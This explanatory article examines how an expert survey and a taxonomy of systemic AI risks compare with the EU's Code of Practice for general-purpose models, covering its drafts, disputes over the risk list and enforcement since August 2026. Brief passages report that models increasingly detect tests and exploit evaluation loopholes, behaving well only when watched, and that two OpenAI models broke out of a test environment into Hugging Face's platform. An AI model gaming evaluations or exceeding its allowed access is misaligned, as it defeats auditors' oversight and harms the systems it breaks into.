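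Incident reporting can do somewhat better, because many small reports may reveal a pattern. But someone first has to recognise each case as an incident, and Smuha argued that societal harm can occur without any individual having much to complain about.

In the taxonomy, Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks are usually cumulative, yet two of the three measures that did best in the survey are checks on a model before its release. These may still be the best of the 27 for every risk. But if the taxonomy is right that harms usually build up slowly, providers would also need to track their models' effects on society for years, and regulators would need ways to act on trends as well as events.

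The experts did not rate how well the measures would reduce the risks of loss of control, economic harm, environmental damage or concentration of power, all of which the taxonomy covers. The omission of loss of control is surprising because AI safety was one of the respondents' fields. An outside audit might help prevent loss of control if the auditors can detect the relevant behaviour. It seems much less likely to prevent unemployment, since a model that passes every safety test can still replace workers, and its reliability may make this easier.

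Estimates that Saeri and colleagues later collected give some idea of how experts might have rated safeguards against the missing risks. For AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, the closest match to loss of control, participants estimated that practical measures would lower the chance of catastrophe by eight percentage points, to 9%. Even with such measures, the estimated chance was higher for environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. One participant thought that centralisation would be hard to reverse "through technical interventions alone", because the companies that develop AI are also well placed to capture its benefits.

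The comparison is rough because Saeri and colleagues described the measures in a single sentence, so participants may have imagined very different policies, and because a risk that starts higher has more room to fall. Still, the persistence of these three risks suggests that the high ratings for audits and incident reports should not be extended to risks the survey left out. Taxes, competition law and energy policy may matter more for those omitted risks than any change a provider makes to its model.

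### Later use and evidence from practice

Researchers at MIT have used the survey mainly as a source of proposals. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 measures from 13 documents and sorted them into four categories and 23 subcategories. They took 28 measures from the survey, one more than its experts rated, but their database records only names and descriptions, not the experts' ratings. They also say that they classified the measures without evaluating their effectiveness or cost.

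Testing and auditing was the largest subcategory, with 127 measures from 12 of the 13 documents. The 13 include the survey, its forerunner and a safety index published by the Future of Life Institute, so this popularity is not independent support for the survey's findings. The researchers also found that documents use the same terms for different things. "Red teaming", for example, means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, but there is little agreement on the methods or on who should do it. Two experts who both endorse an audit may therefore have quite different procedures in mind.

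The survey is one of only seven documents, out of 13, that explicitly link measures to the risks they are meant to reduce. An earlier draft, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), explains that such links are needed because an organisation worried about misinformation would probably need different measures from one worried about dangerous capabilities.

Schuett, Choi and colleagues later surveyed 166 experts on thresholds, another of the eight priorities. Their *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) covered 98 statements about how to set and use them. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that different thresholds should serve different purposes, such as triggering closer scrutiny or pausing development.

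The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evidence that the favoured measures work in practice is still limited. In the most encouraging example, several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through pre-deployment testing that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The assessments changed what the companies did, which is a necessary step, but this does not show that the safeguards prevented an attack.

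The same report warns that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and they exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass both the company's assessment and an outside audit. This weakens the survey's assumption that safeguards are carried out well, because even a diligent and honest auditor may be unable to audit such a model reliably. The survey's assumption of a legal duty also did not yet hold in much of the world. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management was still voluntary.

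Researchers are still working out what to count in incident reporting. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a project to define clear, measurable types of incident and estimate their frequency and severity over time. The project's researchers consulted 42 professionals between January and April 2026. Without such estimates, it would be hard to tell whether a reporting duty works, because reports would probably rise at first even if incidents fell.

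## How the EU Code of Practice treats these risks

The Code of Practice sets out how the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duty under the AI Act to assess and reduce systemic risks. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote it between October 2024 and July 2025, with comments from hundreds of people in industry, universities and civil society. Its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risks.

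### From six risks to four

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) named six systemic risks: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control, the use of AI to speed up AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination. Manipulation included disinformation, election interference, and loss of trust in the media. Signatories could choose to add other risks, such as mass surveillance or harm to the environment.

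The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, open for comment until 15 January 2025, reduced the six risks to five by moving AI research under "loss of human oversight", and kept discrimination. It also added a second list, which included privacy, democratic processes and the environment, for signatories to consider when looking for further risks.

In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination to the second list. That left four compulsory risks, and the drafters now described those on the second list as "for potential consideration". It was unclear how much choice this gave companies. One provision required signatories to select any other systemic risk they could reasonably foresee, provided it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But a note beside the list referred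 to risks that providers "may choose" to assess. Critics called the second list optional, which fits the note better than the provision.

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, keeps the same four risks and calls them "specified systemic risks". They are CBRN attacks and accidents; loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. For all other risks, the final text replaces "potential consideration" with a procedure that every signatory must follow.

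### Measure 2.1 and a slow harm

Measure 2.1 sets out the procedure. Signatories must always assess the four specified risks. They must also list other risks the model could pose that might be systemic, based on five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For this list, they have to draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and the environment. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic. Only systemic risks go forward to the later stages, in which signatories test the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

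Suppose a company's new model runs in data centres that use a lot of electricity and water. The company would find it hard to leave environmental risks off its first list, because the Code includes the environment among its examples and suggests forecasts of energy use as a source of information.

Environmental damage is much more likely to be excluded at the next step. An appendix to the Code lists the conditions in the Act's definition as essential characteristics, and environmental damage may not meet the one about high-impact capabilities. An older model with a billion users may use more electricity than the newest model with a few thousand, so the company can argue that the damage is not specific to advanced capabilities. This argument is weaker for the damage from training, because the most advanced models need the largest training runs. The company could also say that its model accounts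 for a tiny share of Europe's emissions. Every provider could truthfully say this while total emissions kept growing, which is the usual difficulty with cumulative harm.

The appendix also lists six contributing characteristics, which count towards a risk being systemic but are not required. Environmental damage has at least two of them, since it grows with a model's reach and is hard to reverse. It lacks "high velocity", the characteristic of risks that can materialise faster than people can respond. The Code gives no rule for weighing the six characteristics against each other.

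The first draft of the Code treated speed as a neutral description, and a risk could be gradual, sudden or continuously changing. From the second draft on, high speed counted in favour of treating a risk as systemic. Slow harms can still qualify, but favouring fast ones fits awkwardly with the taxonomy's emphasis on cumulative harm.

If the company decides that environmental damage is not systemic, it doesn't have to analyse it further. Its report to the AI Office must still describe how it identified risks, and the Office could challenge the decision. Signatories must also report serious environmental harm within 15 days of learning that their model was involved, whichever risks they identified. This reporting duty suits a chemical spill much better than a gradual rise in electricity use.

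### The thirteen categories and the Code

The table matches the taxonomy's categories with the final Code. Neither Uuk and colleagues nor the Code's drafters made this comparison, and some matches are debatable. "Example" means the Code names the risk as one of those that signatories must draw on when compiling their list of risks.

| Category in the taxonomy | Place in the Code | Closest wording or difference |
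|---|---|---|
| Control | Specified | Loss of control |
| Warfare | Specified | CBRN attacks and accidents |
| Security | Partly specified | Covers cyberattacks; omits arms races and geopolitical instability |
| Information | Partly specified | Covers harmful manipulation; false content is an example |
| Democracy | Example | Democratic processes, which manipulation may also harm |
| Discrimination | Example | Non-discrimination |
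| Economy | Example | Economic security; no mention of job losses or inequality |
| Environment | Example | The environment |
| Fundamental rights | Example | Privacy and freedom of expression, under one of the five broad types |
| Harms to non-humans | Example | Non-human welfare |
| Power | Example | Concentration of power |
| Governance | Absent | No equivalent risk |
| Irreversible change | Absent | Irreversibility is a contributing characteristic |

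The Code leaves out the taxonomy's two categories that looked least like distinct harms. It also names critical infrastructure, which fills a gap in the taxonomy.

The seven examples matter more, because a company may decide that none of them is systemic for its model. They include the environment and the concentration of power, two of the three slow-developing risks that stayed high in Saeri and colleagues' survey even with practical safeguards. The third, inequality and unemployment, is not among the examples.

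### The favoured safeguards and the Code

All three safeguards that did best in the expert survey have a counterpart in the Code. The closest match is risk assessment before release. Signatories must fully assess a model before they put it on the market, and they may proceed only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must also keep monitoring the model afterwards.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A company does not need them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, as shown partly by equal or lower scores on capability tests. It can also go without them if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Evaluators should normally get at least 20 working days and, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with few safeguards. They examine only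 the risks the company has identified, so they are unlikely to reveal that it wrongly excluded discrimination.

The Code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, ranging from two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, and they include near misses mainly as background to a serious incident. The survey's version of the measure was broader, covering near misses and the sharing of security information as well.

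The difference is largest for risk thresholds, another of the survey's eight priorities. The experts rated thresholds set by a third party, whereas the Code lets each company define its own. For the four specified risks, these must be measurable "tiers" based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The second draft had asked for tiers on a fixed scale, comparable between companies where possible, but the drafters dropped this because it conflicted with the freedom to define tiers in different ways. A company must justify its thresholds to the AI Office and leave a safety margin, but it still sets them itself, whereas experts in Schuett and colleagues' later survey favoured a shared decision.

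### The dispute over the list

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, objected to the list in *EU AI Act* (2024), its comments on the first draft. It argued that the drafters had favoured remote dangers over the likelier harm from companies using immature AI on a huge scale. For example, a failure in AI-written code could cause a worldwide computer outage, or a model could misjudge people's entitlement to benefits. It called loss of control "a speculative notion" and said that manipulation depends too much on context to be tested in a model alone. It also suspected that the drafters had chosen risks that large developers already covered in their own safety policies, which would put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

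The claim that cyberattacks and loss of control are remote, which is part of this objection, is now hard to defend. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's platform from a test environment, as Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But the incident does not weaken the argument about careless deployment. Hugging Face repeated the complaint about the selected risks in its *EU AI Act* comments on the third draft, while welcoming the plan for regular updates.

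The third draft drew broader objections about rights. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (CDT, 2025), the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and others told the Commission that companies would now select risks instead of investigating them. They were especially concerned about discrimination, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. They argued that model developers, and not only the makers of finished products, can deal with such risks, because the way a developer trains a model affects those risks.

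Politicians who had negotiated the Act for the Parliament and the Council made a similar complaint that month. They argued that the drafters had confused which models the Act's systemic-risk rules cover with which risks providers must assess. A model's capabilities or reach determine whether the rules apply to it. If they apply, the provider must assess every systemic risk the model poses, including risks to rights and democracy, whether or not those risks come from its most advanced capabilities.

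This is the main legal disagreement, and neither side has a decisive argument. The negotiators can cite the examples in Recital 110 and the Commission's power to designate a model because of its impact. But Article 3(65) ties systemic risk itself to high-impact capabilities. The narrow reading that CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) criticises is therefore close to the wording of the law, even if it gives some of the recital's examples little effect.

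The drafters also had practical reasons for a short list. In the second draft, they explained that they looked for risks that major international frameworks recognised, that a model's provider could meaningfully assess, and that researchers or companies had already begun to test. Requirements had to be proportionate to the risks. Good tests for four risks may well improve safety more than a paragraph on each of thirteen, particularly if the longer list would lead companies to spend their time on paperwork.

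These reasons do not explain why the drafters removed discrimination from the list, however, because they had used the same considerations to choose it as one of the five risks. In the third draft, they explained instead that they were concentrating on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and that other laws or other parts of the AI Act could deal better with some of the rest. This explanation has some merit, because a law on hiring tools can regulate how an employer uses a model, which the model's developer may know little about. But the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will not apply until December 2027, so part of this protection is not yet in place. The critics' concern about sexual images has been addressed more directly. According to Gao, new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent took effect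 on 2 December 2026.

Basing a short list on existing tests can also keep the list short. Companies have less reason to develop tests for a risk they do not have to assess, and the lack of tests then becomes a reason to leave that risk off the next list. Measure 2.1 can prevent this, but only if companies search seriously for other risks or the AI Office makes them do so.

### Whether the papers influenced the Code

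The taxonomy and the Code both separate types of risk from their sources, but the Code probably takes this distinction from the Act, which calls for a taxonomy of the type, nature and sources of systemic risks. The Code's first draft already had this structure when it came out in mid-November 2024, about a week before the date on Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy.

Some later changes are more likely to reflect the taxonomy's influence. Non-human welfare, which few other lists of AI risks mention, first appeared in the second draft, soon after the taxonomy made harm to non-humans a separate category. The drafters added concentration of power to the named examples in the final text. Either idea could have come from the taxonomy, but the drafters received hundreds of submissions and could easily have taken it from someone else.

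Three vice-chairs of the Code's working groups also had connections to the papers or their authors. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the survey, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright, which did not draft the list of risks. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the group on governance, had co-written the 2023 survey that preceded it. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment, worked at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, as did Lucia Velasco, who co-wrote the taxonomy. Some of the drafters therefore probably knew of the papers, but these connections do not show that they used them.

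The final Code cites neither paper, but this means little because it cites very little research of any kind. The second draft is more informative. Its drafters named examples of the international frameworks they had consulted, including work by the G7, the United Nations and the OECD, but neither paper. The final Code also differs from the papers in important ways. Only CBRN, of the four risks in the survey, is a specified risk in its own right, and the drafters removed discrimination from the compulsory list after both papers had come out. The papers may have had a small influence on the examples in the Code, but it could easily have looked the same without them.

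### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

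The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Through a request, the Office can learn whether a company carried out the search that Measure 2.1 requires, but judging whether the company was right to exclude a risk takes expertise. Shortly before the Office's enforcement powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. The Code's chairs had called for a safety unit of 100 in their closing statement, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

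According to Gao, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's negotiators of the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened channels for complaints from the public, companies that build on general-purpose models, and whistleblowers. Tips from insiders could be especially useful for risks that a company has decided not to assess.

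The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) gives guidance on a different part of the Code, explaining who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk. The chairs recommended revising the Code regularly, for example every two years, which would put the first revision in mid-2027. They also wanted the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. This would make it even easier for a company to exclude environmental damage or discrimination.

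Before the Code, few companies' safety policies covered much beyond the kinds of risk it now specifies. In their letter of March 2025, the civil society groups said that only one of the company frameworks the drafters had cited made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Google's and Meta's left out bias and discrimination. Signatories now have to consider other risks too, but they must publish summaries of their policies and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company could therefore tell the AI Office why it had excluded discrimination, and the people affected might never see its reasons.
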